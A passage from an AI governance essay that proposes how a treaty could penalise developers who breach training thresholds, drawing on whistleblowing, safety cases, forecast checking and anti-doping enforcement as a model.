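Halving the ban for a developer that confesses to a deliberate breach is worthwhile, though it may seem too generous, provided the developer deletes the model and hands over its records. Other governments are safer knowing about a hidden model, and without the discount, a developer that has already hidden one gains nothing by confessing. It would serve 36 months for certain, compared with an expected 36*q* months if it stays quiet, where *q* is its chance of being caught. With the discount, it would serve 18 months, so confessing shortens its expected ban whenever *q* is above 50%.

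An employee may be more likely to come forward than the company. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and promises to protect them from retaliation. A treaty should also let employees report directly to the inspectors.

### Paperwork can replace care

If records decide the penalty, companies will produce them for that purpose. They may write long forecasts that nobody uses and run easy tests just to meet the schedule. Existing arrangements already have this weakness. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A company could follow its procedures and pass such a review while still making poor decisions.

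Regulators can make this worse by treating paperwork as proof. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the EU code are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's own text, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A treaty panel should also be free to find that a developer followed its framework and was still careless.

Forecasts are useful here because they can be checked against what happens. Suppose a developer gives each of ten training runs a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and three of them cross it. If the forecasts were right and the runs independent, the chance of three or more crossings would be about 1%. The panel would then have good reason to distrust the developer's next forecast, however thorough it looked. Inspectors can similarly check the developer's tests by repeating a random sample.

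A treaty could also require the developer to explain why its records support its decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. If a developer argues that its model cannot hack a hospital because it failed a certain test, reviewers can ask whether the test resembled a hospital's network. Test results alone give them no claim to challenge. The reviewers need to be independent. Anthropic's policy is a reasonable starting point because it excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on work from AI companies.

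Some developers will still document precautions they do not take. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, argues that it is better for companies to be honest about their constraints than to retain commitments they will not follow. That is sensible for a voluntary policy, but a treaty should set the minimum precautions itself. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a finding of fault by promising very little.

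### Governments may protect their own companies

The more serious objection is that a government will be reluctant to punish a company that brings it money and military strength. It could accept that a model crossed the threshold and then find that the developer had used utmost caution. A penalty that depends on fault makes this much easier than a fixed one would.

Anti-doping law has several safeguards against national favouritism. WADA can appeal against lenient decisions and order an organisation to pursue a case. If the organisation refuses, WADA can give the case to another and make the first pay for it. A ban that one organisation imposes applies automatically in every sport and country.

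A treaty body could not send another country's prosecutors into a company's offices, but drafters can borrow the rest of the anti-doping system. An international panel with no members from the developer's country should decide the level of fault. The home government would have 90 days to impose the training ban and would be in breach of the treaty if it missed the deadline, whatever its reasons. The other parties would also enforce the ban by denying the developer access to their data centres, chips and markets.

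This would work well against a company that depends on foreign chips or customers, but much less well against a military laboratory in a country that makes its own chips, or against a government willing to leave the treaty. Bans have worked more easily in sport because an athlete who ignores hers has nowhere important left to compete.
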